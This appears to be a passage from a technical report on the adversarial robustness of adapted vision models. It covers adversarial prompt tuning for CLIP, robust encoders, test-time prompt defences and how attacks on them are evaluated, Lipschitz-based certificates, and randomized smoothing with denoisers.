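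| What is trained | Clean, 1/255 | Robust, 1/255 | Clean, 4/255 | Robust, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (hand-written prompts) | 45.2 | 32.1 | 33.0 | 10.3 |
| Pixel prompt | 50.6 | 39.0 | 34.4 | 13.1 |
| Linear head | 71.1 | 56.9 | 54.9 | 27.5 |
| Shared context | 70.9 | 54.3 | 54.9 | 24.8 |
| Class-specific contexts | 73.5 | 57.1 | 59.4 | 27.0 |

With perturbations of up to 4/255, class-specific contexts raised clean accuracy by 26.4 points and robust accuracy by 16.7 over hand-written prompts. A single shared vector, the "one word" of the title, raised them by 13 and 8.5 points. Much of the robust gain came from classifying more clean images correctly, but the share of correct answers that survived the attack also rose, from 31% with hand-written prompts to 45% with class-specific contexts. The gain persisted under AutoAttack, where robust accuracy was 22.5% with class-specific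 contexts and 8.6% with hand-written prompts.

With this much data, an adversarially trained linear head was about as robust as the text prompts, which is expected if a text prompt is another way of choosing a linear classifier. Text prompts do better when data is scarce, because the text encoder provides a sensible starting classifier that the linear head has to learn from scratch. With one training picture per class at 1/255, the shared context had 35.1% robust accuracy, while the linear head had 21.7%, well below the hand-written prompts. The pixel prompt improved results least, but Li, Guan and colleagues trained it on perturbations computed without it, which may have limited its gains.

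Li, Guan and colleagues also tested attacks computed with a prompt other than the learned one. The shared context had 35.3% robust accuracy against attacks computed with "a photo of a", compared with 24.8% when the attack used the learned prompt. For class-specific contexts, the figures were 42.1% and 27.0%. Using a different prompt also made adversarial training less effective. A shared context trained on 16 pictures per class had only 12.3% robust accuracy when they computed all the training perturbations with "a photo of a", compared with 20.2% when they used the current prompt.

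Several short contexts can give better robustness than one long context. *MoAPT* (2025) found that two or four contexts of 16 vectors each gave about 4 points more robust accuracy than a single context of 32 or 64 vectors.

### How much depends on the image encoder

Li, Guan and colleagues found that an ordinary CLIP image encoder was no more robust with the method than with hand-written prompts, and that training sometimes collapsed. They give no figures, but the result agrees with the low robustness that Hua and colleagues found in CLIP with other adapters.

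The linear form of the classifier helps to explain this. The correct class y leads another class j by

(t_y − t_j) · z(x)

and an attack that moves the picture's vector by Δ changes this lead by (t_y − t_j) · Δ. A text prompt can change t_y and t_j, but it has no influence on how large Δ can be. At best, it can pick directions in which the encoder is hard to move and the classes still differ. An ordinary CLIP encoder seems to offer few such directions.

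Adversarial training of the prompt still matters when the encoder is robust. Li, Guan and colleagues compared shared contexts trained on attacked and on clean images, using 16 images per class at 4/255. On average over the 11 datasets, training on attacked images raised robust accuracy by 6.9 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3.8 points. A prompt trained on clean images would therefore have about 13.3% robust accuracy, compared with 20.2% for the adversarial one. By the subtraction that Hua and colleagues used, adversarial training of the prompt accounts for about a third of the final robustness and the encoder for the rest. This split is within the range they found for linear probing. Text prompts thus mostly support the view that robustness is inherited, but training the prompt only on clean images loses a good part of the robustness the encoder allows.

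The benefit is smaller on classes the prompt was not trained on. A shared context trained on ImageNet raised average robust accuracy on ten other datasets from 10.4% to 12.1%. A linear head can't classify new classes because it has no weights for them.

### TeCoA, FARE and later robust encoders

The encoder in these experiments came from TeCoA, a method Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023. TeCoA adversarially trains the image encoder's weights on labelled images while keeping the text vectors fixed, whereas adversarial prompt tuning trains the prompt and freezes the encoder. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), the original recipe used only two PGD steps at 1/255 and ran for ten epochs.

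TeCoA makes the encoder good at the labels it is trained on, at some cost to everything else CLIP could recognise. FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues proposed in *Robust CLIP* (2024), avoids labels and text altogether:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖γ‖ ≤ ε of ‖ z_θ(x + γ) − z₀(x) ‖² ]

z₀ is the original, frozen image encoder. Training pulls the new encoder's vector for the attacked image towards the original encoder's vector for the clean one, so prompts written for the original CLIP should still work. FARE did worse than TeCoA on ImageNet, but on other datasets its clean accuracy was close to the original CLIP's and its robustness was only slightly below TeCoA's. The same paper improved TeCoA by using ten PGD steps and a different optimiser.

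Later work has changed the scale of training and the text used in it. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, trained a CLIP model adversarially from scratch on web-scale data instead of fine-tuning a finished one, and report about 20% more robustness on ImageNet than the best earlier models. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) points out that a perturbation computed against "a photo of a cat" may overfit to that phrase and fail against "an image of a cat". It therefore uses richer descriptions of each class. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports higher clean accuracy than TeCoA on every dataset in a zero-shot comparison, where the model isn't trained on the test classes. Better encoders should help text prompts, since the encoder limits what a prompt can do.

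### Prompts tuned for each test picture

Another line of work leaves the encoder as it is and learns a new text prompt for every picture that arrives. There are no labels at that point, so the prompt has to learn from the picture itself. Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *R-TPT*, do this as follows:

1. Make 63 altered copies of the picture, for example by cropping and flipping, and keep the original as the 64th.
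2. Run all 64 through CLIP with "a photo of a" and select those with low entropy, meaning the ones on which CLIP is most confident.
3. Change the prompt by one gradient step that makes CLIP still more confident on the selected copies.
4. Classify all 64 with the new prompt and average the results, giving more weight to copies whose image vectors are close to their nearest neighbours.
5. Discard the prompt and start again with the next picture.

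An earlier method, TPT, minimised the entropy of the average prediction p̄ over the selected copies. That quantity has two parts:

H(p̄) = average of H(p_i) + average of KL( p_i ‖ p̄ )

Suppose CLIP assigns a 90% probability to "cat" for an attacked picture and a 90% probability to "dog" for a crop of it. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.33, but the average of the two is 50–50, with an entropy of 0.69. The remaining 0.37 is the KL term. Reducing it makes the two predictions agree, possibly on the wrong answer, so Sheng and colleagues drop it. *SS-TPT* (Kim and Um, 2026) restores it but gives more weight to copies whose predictions stay stable under small changes and whose vectors lie close to the others.

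The tuned prompt contributes little of the measured robustness. Sheng and colleagues tested a standard CLIP ResNet-50 on ImageNet and four variants of it at 1/255. Average robust accuracy over the five datasets was 0.3% without a defence, 0.7% with a prompt tuned by TPT, 29.5% with plain averaging over the copies and no tuning, and 35.4% with the full method. (Their averages over eight smaller datasets are less reliable, because the robust accuracies for one of them, Aircraft, merely repeat the clean ones.)

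Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying Vision-Language Models via Test-Time Prompt Adaptation*, propose RITA, which compares the whole set of copies with several text vectors per class. It uses optimal transport, which finds the way to match two sets of points with the smallest total distance. The distance between an image vector and a text vector is 1 minus their cosine, and RITA picks the class with the smallest total. RITA also stores confident image vectors from earlier test pictures and compares new pictures with them. This gives it information that methods working on one picture at a time don't have, although the paper describes every method as handling each picture independently.

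The next table gives their averages over eight datasets, in per cent. The standard encoder is a ViT-B/32 attacked with a budget of 1/255, and the budget for the other two is probably the same.

| Image encoder | Clean, no defence | Robust, no defence | Robust, plain averaging | Robust, RITA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 53.6 | 4.7 | 48.3 | 49.7 |
| TeCoA | 35.2 | 23.8 | 30.9 | 31.7 |
| FARE | 46.4 | 23.3 | 39.9 | 41.0 |

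RITA improves on plain averaging by only 0.8 to 1.4 points and takes 1.76 seconds per picture on a ViT-B/16. Using fewer altered copies would be faster, but reports differ on how much robustness this would lose. Sheng and colleagues report a loss of one point on a dataset of human actions when they went from 64 copies to 16, while Kim and Um report that the same method lost more than ten points on Caltech101 when they went from 63 to 15.

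### Attacks on prompts that change with the picture

In the table, the standard encoder is by far the least robust of the three without a defence, but the most robust with RITA or plain averaging. This is probably because Zhu and colleagues computed the attacks on CLIP without the defence. Sheng and colleagues did the same, arguing that real attackers have the public model but don't know what the owner has added. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) describes this as the standard "white-box" setting for such defences, but in this report's terms it is a transferred attack.

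Cropping or resizing an image can destroy much of the effect of a perturbation computed on a fragile encoder. A perturbation has to change larger features to fool a robust encoder, and those changes are more likely to survive a crop. This transferred attack therefore makes adversarial training of the encoder look harmful, which is evidence against transferred attacks as the better test.

The results for different attacks also suggest that the tests measure transfer. The table shows the robust accuracy (%) of a ViT-B/16 at 1/255.

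| Attack | No defence | R-TPT | RITA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 1.4 | 48.2 | 50.5 |
| PGD, seven steps | 1.8 | 50.5 | 52.7 |
| AutoAttack | 3.2 | 52.6 | 55.4 |
| "Adaptive" | 6.1 | 50.6 | 53.4 |
| DI, designed to transfer | 4.9 | 44.2 | 46.2 |

FGSM does more damage to both defences than PGD or AutoAttack, although it is normally much weaker. The most effective attack is DI, which randomly resizes the picture while computing gradients. It is less effective than PGD on undefended CLIP, but its perturbations remain more effective in the altered copies. Zhu and colleagues say only that their "adaptive" attack takes the augmentations (the changes that produce the copies) into account. Since it does slightly less damage than plain PGD, it can't be a good estimate of the worst case.

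A full-pipeline attack has to account for the way the prompt changes with the attacked picture. If v₀ is the starting prompt and v\*(x) the tuned one, the gradient is

dL/dx = ∂L/∂x + (∂v\*/∂x)ᵀ · ∂L/∂v\*

The first term covers the perturbation's effect on the copies and their weights, with the prompt held fixed. The second covers the perturbation's effect on the prompt. To compute the second term, the attacker has to differentiate through the tuning step, which already contains a gradient.

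In practice, the second term is likely to be almost zero. R-TPT and RITA both take a single step with Adam or its variant AdamW. These optimisers divide each gradient by its recent size, so the first step moves every number in the prompt up or down by about the learning rate, 0.005. A small change to the image usually doesn't alter any of these directions, so the derivative is close to zero, even though the prompt can still change abruptly when a direction flips. The attacker would need to replace this step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients.

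The attack also has to average over the random copies and recompute the selection of confident ones at every step. For RITA, it also has to include the stored vectors, which an attacker might be able to corrupt by sending misleading pictures first. With 64 copies, 100 PGD steps take 6,400 forward and backward passes through the image encoder for each picture, not counting any averaging over draws. This takes a lot of compute but is feasible on a sample of the test set.

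A simpler attack might be enough. Averaging over copies accounts for most of the measured robustness, so the attacker could directly increase the loss of the averaged prediction, updating the prompt after every step but treating it as constant when computing the gradient. Any resulting image that fools the complete system counts as a real failure.

No published evaluation appears to have attacked the full pipeline of test-time prompt tuning. *ATAC* (2025) attacked complete pipelines and averaged over the random transformations, but neither of the two CLIP defences it tested tunes a prompt. Croce and colleagues tested nine similar defences for ordinary image classifiers. None significantly improved on the model it protected, and some made it weaker.

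## Which guarantees about the backbone still hold after adaptation

Some backbones come with proofs of robustness as well as good results under attack. What a proof covers determines whether it still applies after someone adds a prompt and an output mapping.

### Measured robustness, certificates and Lipschitz bounds

The robust accuracy that developers publish for a backbone is an average over test pictures from the old task, while a certificate covers one picture and every perturbation within a stated radius. A Lipschitz bound limits how fast the scores can change anywhere:

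‖s(z) − s(z′)‖ ≤ L · ‖z − z′‖ for all pictures z and z′

Here s(z) is the vector of the backbone's scores and L is a fixed number. The bars stand for Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. Most certificates use this measure instead of the largest change to any one pixel value.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network can be robust without being certifiable, or certifiable without being robust. An adversarially trained network may be very hard to fool even if there is no way to prove it. A linear classifier is easy to certify because there is a formula for an input's distance from the decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny. A certificate also proves only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. This matters for prompts with low clean accuracy, since a system that gives every image the same label has an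 unlimited certified radius.

A backbone's measured robustness on ImageNet doesn't guarantee robustness after adaptation. A second network could give the same scores as a robust backbone on every ImageNet test picture and everything within ε of one, but be fragile everywhere else. Both networks would have the same robust accuracy on ImageNet. A traffic sign inside a learned border is far from any ImageNet picture, so it falls where the second network is fragile, and a user can't determine from the published figure which network they have. Real networks may be less fragile than this, but establishing that takes experiments.

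Certificates for ImageNet pictures don't cover a prompted traffic sign, because it is a different input, so the user needs a new certificate for the prompted picture z = g(x) + δ ⊙ M. A Lipschitz bound on the backbone still holds, because it applies to every input. In both cases, the user still has to convert the guarantee from the prompted picture to the original one, and from the old labels to the new ones.

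### How much a perturbation grows before it reaches the backbone

With a fixed mask, the prompt cancels out of the difference between the attacked and the clean input:

[ g(x + γ) + δ ⊙ M ] − [ g(x) + δ ⊙ M ] = g(γ)

This works because padding and interpolation are linear. The backbone receives the perturbation g(γ), whatever the prompt is.

Padding surrounds the perturbation γ with zeros, which changes neither its largest value nor its Euclidean length. A certified radius of 0.5 for the prompted image therefore also holds for the original image.

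Enlarging a 32×32 image to 224×224 by nearest-neighbour interpolation copies each pixel into a 7×7 block. The largest change per pixel value in a perturbation stays the same, but the perturbation's Euclidean length grows by a factor of 7 because each squared change is counted 49 times. A guaranteed radius of 0.5 for the prompted image therefore becomes 0.5/7, or about 0.07, for the original. The more usual bilinear interpolation increases the length of finely patterned perturbations by less, but it still multiplies the length of a uniform brightness change by 7, so the user still has to divide the radius by 7.

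The radius is smaller partly because the original picture has fewer values. Spread evenly, a perturbation of length 0.5 over 150,528 values and one of length 0.07 over 3,072 values both change each value by about a third of a colour level. With padding, however, the full 0.5 applies to the 3,072 values of the original picture, or about 2.3 levels each. Padding therefore has an advantage for Euclidean certificates, although full-image prompts usually had higher robust accuracy in experiments.

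An image-dependent mask adds another term. If m is the mask generator, the backbone receives

g(γ) + δ ⊙ [ m(g(x + γ)) − m(g(x)) ]

If m has a Lipschitz bound L_m, and δ_max is the largest absolute value in the pattern, the length of this is at most (1 + δ_max · L_m) · ‖g(γ)‖. With δ_max = 0.5 and L_m = 4, the factor is 3, and the radius of 0.07 shrinks to 0.024. Cai and colleagues' generator computes a small mask and copies each value into a square patch. With patches 8 pixels wide, this copying alone would multiply L_m by 8. The generator is small, so its owner could probably keep L_m low by penalising high values during training.

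This derivation doesn't apply to token prompts. They take part in attention and so change the function the transformer computes, which means a certificate for the transformer without prompts doesn't carry over to the transformer with them.

### From old labels to new ones

If the backbone's top label for the prompted picture is certified not to change within some radius, the adapted model's prediction is certified within that radius too, provided the label mapping is one-to-one and maps that top label to one of the new classes. Within the radius, the top label scores higher than all 999 others, including the few that the mapping uses, so the new prediction can't change.

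The certificate for the backbone's top label does not guarantee the adapted system's answer if that label has no partner among the new classes. Suppose an image scores 5.0 for "tabby", 3.0 for "Persian cat" and 2.9 for "beagle", and the mapping pairs cat with "Persian cat" and dog with "beagle". The system answers "cat". A perturbation that swaps the scores of "Persian cat" and "beagle" changes the answer to "dog", even though "tabby" is still the top label. On a ten-class task, the top label will often have no partner, because 990 of the 1,000 old labels have none.

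Prompt Boundary Loosening would let certificates carry over for more old labels, because it gives each new class a block of them. As long as the top label is in a block, that block stays on top. On StanfordCars, with 196 classes and blocks of five, the number of old labels for which a certificate carries over rises from 196 to 980.

A top-label certificate is never enough for a general linear mapping, because the new scores also depend on labels that aren't on top. Suppose a backbone with three old labels gives scores of (10, 4, 1), and the mapping is

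A = s₁ + s₂ and B = s₁ + s₃ + 2.

A wins 14 to 13. If an attack changes the scores to (10, 3, 2.5), the first old label is still far ahead, but B wins 14.5 to 13. To rule this out, the user needs limits on how far the scores, or the differences between them, can move. For example, if no score could move by more than 0.4, A's lead of 1 could shrink by at most 0.8.

### A worked example with a Lipschitz bound

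A Lipschitz bound provides such limits. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, state the result for a network whose last layer is linear. For a prompted classifier, the output mapping takes the place of the last layer and the backbone is everything before it. Writing W_y for the row of W that computes the new score t_y, the certified radius for the original picture is

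r = min over k ≠ y of (t_y − t_k) / ( c · L · ‖W_y − W_k‖ )

where c is 1 for padding and 7 for enlargement from 32×32 to 224×224. With a one-to-one mapping, ‖W_y − W_k‖ is always √2.

Suppose a backbone has L = 1 and the system classifies a picture as a cat, with scores of 3.0 for cat, 1.6 for dog and 0.2 for ship.

| Competing class | Lead of "cat" | ‖W_cat − W_k‖ | Lead divided by distance |
|---|---|---|---|
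| Dog | 1.4 | 2 | 0.70 |
| Ship | 2.8 | 5 | 0.56 |

The certified radius is 0.56 with padding and 0.08 with enlargement. Ship sets the limit even though dog is the runner-up, because ship's weights differ more from cat's than dog's weights do. Multiplying W and b by ten doesn't enlarge the radius, since it multiplies cat's leads and the distances between the weights equally.

A certified radius of 0.56 is too small to cover the attacks in most of the experiments. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 values by 4/255 has a Euclidean length of 0.87, which grows to 6.1 when the image is enlarged for the backbone. A Euclidean certificate would need at least these radii to cover every perturbation that the per-pixel budget allows.

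A large lead does not guarantee robustness unless the Lipschitz constant L is also known. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 picture. An ordinary ResNet-56 gave the correct label a lead of 10.2, but that lead vanished within a distance of about 0.07 from the picture. A network built to have L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

### Backbones with a known bound

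The easy way to bound L is to multiply the bounds of the individual layers. For an ordinary network the product is usually far too large, because no single perturbation grows by the maximum at every layer. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that the product was about 40 times too large in a small network trained without any control on L. With the other approximations included, the certified radius was about 1/80 of the smallest perturbation that fooled the network.

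Lipschitz bounds are even harder to obtain for transformers. Brau and colleagues explain that the attention layer multiplies functions of the input together, so its rate of change has no upper limit over all possible inputs. Pixel values are limited, so some finite L must exist for valid pictures, but it could be enormous. They know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. This rules out useful Lipschitz bounds for the ordinary ViT and Swin backbones in the prompting literature.

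*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) instead estimates L near each picture in order to reject attacked pictures. Its guarantee holds only where the estimate is high enough, which was the case for 63 to 80% of successful attacks on standard ImageNet models. The owner of a deployed system normally can't check this condition, because it depends on both the clean and the attacked picture and the owner sees only one of them.

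The other approach is to build a backbone with a known L from the start. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses only operations that never increase the distance between two inputs, such as rotations, shifts and absolute values, so L is 1 for the whole network. One model with two billion parameters reached 57.0% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14). Another, trained for a radius of 1, reached 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-50, which is far smaller, has 76% clean accuracy.

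Nobody seems to have learned a visual prompt on such a backbone. The bound also limits how far a prompt can move the scores, but this should rarely matter, because a border pattern around a CIFAR picture can have an L2 norm in the hundreds. The radii are the bigger problem, because a radius of 1 at the backbone's input would cover the whole 4/255 budget on a padded CIFAR picture, which needs 0.87, but not on an enlarged one, which needs 6.1.

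Any error in L carries over to the adapted system's certificates. A common algorithm for bounding a layer approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a faulty program that certified a model on 98.42% of MNIST images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded more often than that percentage allows.

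### Zhou and colleagues' risk bound

Zhou and colleagues offer a different kind of guarantee, an upper limit on the adapted system's adversarial risk. This is the probability that some perturbation within ε causes a wrong answer. An earlier bound without attacks, which *Model Reprogramming* (2022) summarises, adds two things: the backbone's error on the old task, and the distance between its features for old pictures and for prompted new ones. Zhou and colleagues' version has four terms:

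R_T( f_out ∘ f_S ∘ f_in ) ≤ R_S( f_S ) + D + R_T( f_out ∘ f\*_S ∘ f_in ) + λ

S is the old task and T is the new one. The risks on the right are margin risks, which also include a partial penalty when the correct label scores only slightly higher than the next best label, so they are never lower than the ordinary adversarial risk.

- R_S( f_S ) is the backbone's own risk under attack on the old task.
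- D is the discrepancy between the tasks. It compares how much the backbone disagrees with another network f′ under attack on the old task and, with the prompt and mapping around both, on the new task. D is the largest gap between these two disagreements for any f′ in the class of networks considered.
- R_T( f_out ∘ f\*_S ∘ f_in ) is the risk on the new task after replacing the backbone with f\*_S, the most robust network in the class on the old task, and keeping the same prompt and mapping.
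- λ is the risk of f\*_S on the old task.

The proof goes as follows:

1. If the adapted system gives a wrong answer, it either disagrees with the version built on f\*_S or shares that version's mistake. Its risk is therefore at most the disagreement between the two on the new task plus the third term.
2. Add R_S( f_S ) and subtract it again.
3. Two networks that are both right under attack also agree with each other. Their disagreement on the old task is therefore at most R_S( f_S ) + λ, so −R_S( f_S ) is at most λ minus that disagreement.
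4. What remains is the disagreement on the new task minus the disagreement on the old one, which is at most D by definition.

The backbone's robustness appears in the proof only at step 2, which adds and subtracts it. The inequality from step 1 doesn't include it and is at least as tight. A more robust backbone lowers the first term of the theorem, but this doesn't prove that the adapted system's risk goes down.

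The bound is also too loose to be useful on real networks. The robust XCiT-S12 had 39.86% robust accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 4/255, so its source risk is at least 0.60. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the bound is informative only if the other three terms add up to less than 0.40. If this XCiT were itself the most robust network in the class, λ would also be at least 0.60 and the total at least 1.2. The standard XCiT had 0.00% robust accuracy on ImageNet, so the first term alone brings the bound to 1. The theorem therefore can't explain why that backbone's measured error under attack on CIFAR-10 was only 56% with adversarial prompting.

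D is hard to compute because it requires searching over every network in the class and attacking each one. It is also probably large. Suppose the class contains a network f′ that matches the backbone on and around ImageNet pictures but gives different answers on prompted ones. Its disagreement with the backbone is then 1 on the new task and at most R_S( f_S ) on the old one. D is therefore at least 1 − R_S( f_S ), so the first two terms alone add up to at least 1. A class of large networks very likely contains such an f′, since f′ only has to differ from the backbone on pictures that look nothing like ImageNet.

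Zhou and colleagues say the theorem validates their experiments, in which robust backbones and adversarial prompting both helped. But the theorem would also be consistent with the opposite results.

### Guarantees for linear probes

Nern and colleagues get a more useful result by looking at how far an attack moves the features of the new pictures. For a linear classifier W on frozen features h(x), they prove that the prediction y can't change if

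‖h(x + γ) − h(x)‖ ≤ min over k ≠ y of (t_y − t_k) / ‖W_y − W_k‖

for every γ within the budget. This is Tsuzuku and colleagues' condition with the actual movement of the features in place of L · ‖γ‖. It also applies to a learned output mapping if the scores replace the features and the prompt is in place.

They also prove a bound on the average loss. For the usual cross-entropy loss on a given set of pictures, an attack can raise it by at most

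2 · max over k of ‖W_k‖ · (average over pictures of the largest ‖h(x + γ) − h(x)‖)

The last factor, called the adversarial sensitivity score, needs no labels, so a user can estimate it before training anything. The table shows the paper's results for a robust ImageNet backbone with linear probing, with accuracies and shares as percentages.

| New task | Sensitivity score | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share meeting the condition |
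|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | 2.75 | 91.2 | 85.3 | 56.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92 | 16 | 0.1 |
| Greyscale clothes | 53.2 | 87 | 0 | 0 |

On ImageNet itself the score was 1.27. The score correctly ranks the three tasks by robustness, while clean accuracy does not reflect the differences. Scores can be compared only within one backbone, because multiplying all the features by ten also multiplies the score by ten.

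Every image that met the condition withstood the attack, but so did many that didn't meet it, so the condition misses many robust images. The loss bound is looser, allowing an increase of about 60 on CIFAR-10, where the measured increase was 4.14. Smaller weights do help, as the bound implies. When Nern and colleagues penalised large weights, the increase fell to 3.57 on CIFAR-10 and from 9.4 to 7.3 on the clothing images.

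A certificate needs an upper limit on how far the features can move. Nern and colleagues measured how far the features moved under an attack, and a stronger attack might move them further, so these figures are not certificates. The theory doesn't cover methods that change the features, such as full fine-tuning, which reached 38.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 63.5% on the clothing images with the same backbone.

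Several later results also link a new classifier's robustness to the frozen features. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* measures this link but doesn't prove it. Under attack, for example, the self-supervised model MoCoV3 lost 54% of its accuracy on ImageNet and 56% after linear probing on other tasks. Kumano and Xing and colleagues prove theorems about the link, but these concern average loss or error under an assumed data distribution, so they don't certify individual images.

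*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) gives certificates for features that form roughly one bell-shaped cloud per class. If the real features are a distance d from this structure, certified accuracy falls by at most √(d/2), or 10 percentage points for d = 0.02. The certified radius depends on a Lipschitz constant for the encoder near each picture. The paper estimates this constant, so the guarantee is proven only if the estimate is at least as large as the true value.

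*REaaS* (Qu, Jia and Gong, 2023) shows how to certify a classifier when someone else runs the frozen encoder. The user asks the service for an image's features and calculates how far those features can move without changing the new classifier's answer. The service then uses binary search, with an upper bound on how far the features can move, to find the largest change to the image that provably keeps them within that distance. A user with a fixed pixel prompt could do the same by sending the prompted image and dividing the returned radius by c.

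In *REaaS*, Qu and colleagues also compared ways of pretraining the encoder. They pretrained on Tiny-ImageNet, trained the new classifier on house numbers, and certified it with randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over the classifier's predictions on noisy copies of its input. The average certified radius was 0.011 with an ordinary encoder, 0.014 with an adversarially trained one, and 0.275 with one whose training penalised a bound on how far its features can move. Adversarial pretraining may well have made the encoder harder to attack, but it barely increased the robustness that could be certified. *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning* (2024) also derives a robustness guarantee from the features, and reports that its regularised training improved both robustness and clean accuracy after transfer.

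## Certifying the adapted system itself

A certificate for the backbone has to be converted before it covers the adapted system, and the conversion often weakens the guarantee or fails. Randomized smoothing avoids the conversion by treating the whole adapted system as one classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a vote over the resulting labels. If one label wins by a large enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no small perturbation can change the winner.

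### A vote over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the strongest possible version of this guarantee and gave a procedure for using it:

1. Choose a noise level σ. Make 100 copies of the picture, add independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and classify them all. The most common label is the candidate.
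2. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get the candidate label.
3. Turn the count into a lower limit p on the true probability of that label, with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above one half, return the label and a certified radius. Otherwise abstain.

The radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a draw from the standard bell curve stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.25, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is about 0.32.

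The proof rests on the overlap between two clouds of noisy copies, one around the clean picture and one around the attacked picture. A perturbation γ moves the cloud by γ, and if the move is small compared with σ, the two clouds mostly coincide. The worst case is a classifier whose decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to γ. The candidate's share of the vote then falls from p to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖γ‖/σ )

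In the example, a perturbation of length 0.1 can lower the share from 90% to no less than 81%, and lowering it to 50% takes a length of at least 0.32. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote alone.

A radius of 0.32 is well short of the 0.87 needed to cover every change of 4/255 to a 32×32 colour picture. Reaching 0.87 with σ = 0.5 would take a vote of about 96%, on pictures with twice as much noise.

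The number of copies also limits the radius, because even a unanimous vote doesn't prove that p is 1. With σ = 0.25, the largest possible radius is 0.95 with 100,000 copies, 0.80 with 10,000 and 0.62 with 1,000. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, report that 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies are enough with minimal loss. That is plausible for images where the vote is well short of unanimous. If 90% of the copies agree, using 1,000 copies instead of 100,000 only lowers the radius from 0.32 to 0.28.

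Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so 10,000 certificates could include about ten false ones. Hu and colleagues consider this unacceptable for security-critical uses and say that a lower error rate would take many more copies. But under the formula, with 100,000 copies and a unanimous vote, cutting the error rate to one in a million lowers the radius only from 0.95 to 0.91.

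### Why the proof works for any prompt

For a pixel prompt, the classifier f in the vote is the complete system, from the original picture x to the new label. Smoothing runs f on noisy copies of x and uses only the resulting labels. The theorem assumes nothing about f, so it holds for any pattern δ and any output mapping. It also holds for image-dependent masks, deep token prompts, adapters and LoRA, which a certificate for the backbone either handles badly or doesn't cover. Because smoothing adds noise to the original picture, the radius applies directly to the pixels that the attacker controls and doesn't need to be divided by 7 when the system enlarges the picture.

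The guarantee covers only the majority vote over noisy copies of a picture, so the owner has to deploy that vote. Classifying a picture takes fewer copies than certifying it. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' ResNet-50 classified an ImageNet picture in 0.15 seconds, compared with 110 seconds for certification, but it abstained on 12% of pictures. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on only 1%. An attacker can also make the system abstain by using a perturbation slightly smaller than the certified radius to make the vote close.

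### Ordinary backbones and noisy pictures

The theorem holds for any classifier, but the radius is useful only if the classifier recognises noisy pictures. On a 224×224 colour picture, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical Euclidean length of 97, about 200 times the radius of 0.5 that papers usually report. An ordinary backbone was not trained on such pictures, so its predictions for noisy copies of the same picture disagree.

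Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, smoothed an ordinary ResNet-50 without changing it. It had 12% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 4% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the system classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least that size. A ResNet-50 trained on noisy pictures reached 52%.

Adversarial pretraining may not help much, since it prepares a network for small, carefully chosen changes rather than large random ones. When Qu and colleagues tested it with smoothing, it barely increased the average certified radius.

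### Putting a denoiser in front

To avoid retraining the frozen backbone on noise, Salman and colleagues put a denoising network D in front of it. The vote is then over f(D(x + noise)), and the theorem still applies because D is part of the classifier. They trained D so that the classifier would give each denoised image the same label as the original. This raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 4% to 33%. Accuracy reached 31% when they trained D on substitute classifiers, so the method also works for someone who can only send images to an online service. Each noise level needs its own denoiser.

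*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) replaced the custom denoiser with a public diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures. One such model handles every noise level. Diffusion models normally generate a picture in many small steps, but Carlini and colleagues used only one, because with many steps the model tended to invent details that changed what the picture showed.

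The table gives results on ImageNet in per cent. Clean accuracy is for the noise level that did best at radius 0.5.

| System | Classifier's weights | Clean | Certified, radius 0.5 | Certified, radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no denoiser | Unchanged | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| ResNet-50, custom denoiser | Unchanged | 60 | 33 | 14 |
| ResNet-50, no denoiser | Trained on noise | 70 | 52 | 39 |
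| BEiT-large, diffusion model | Unchanged | 82.8 | 71.1 | 54.3 |
| BEiT-v2 base, diffusion model | Unchanged | 73 | 62 | 54 |
| BEiT-v2 base, diffusion model | Fine-tuned | 79 | 74 | 64 |

The large version of BEiT, a vision transformer, is a much better classifier than a ResNet-50, which accounts for part of the jump from 33% to 71.1%; the denoiser isn't responsible for all of it. With BEiT, certified accuracy at radius 1.0 is 54.3%, far above the 22.4% of LipNeXt, the network with a built-in Lipschitz bound. However, LipNeXt needs only one pass per image, and its certificates are never wrong by chance.

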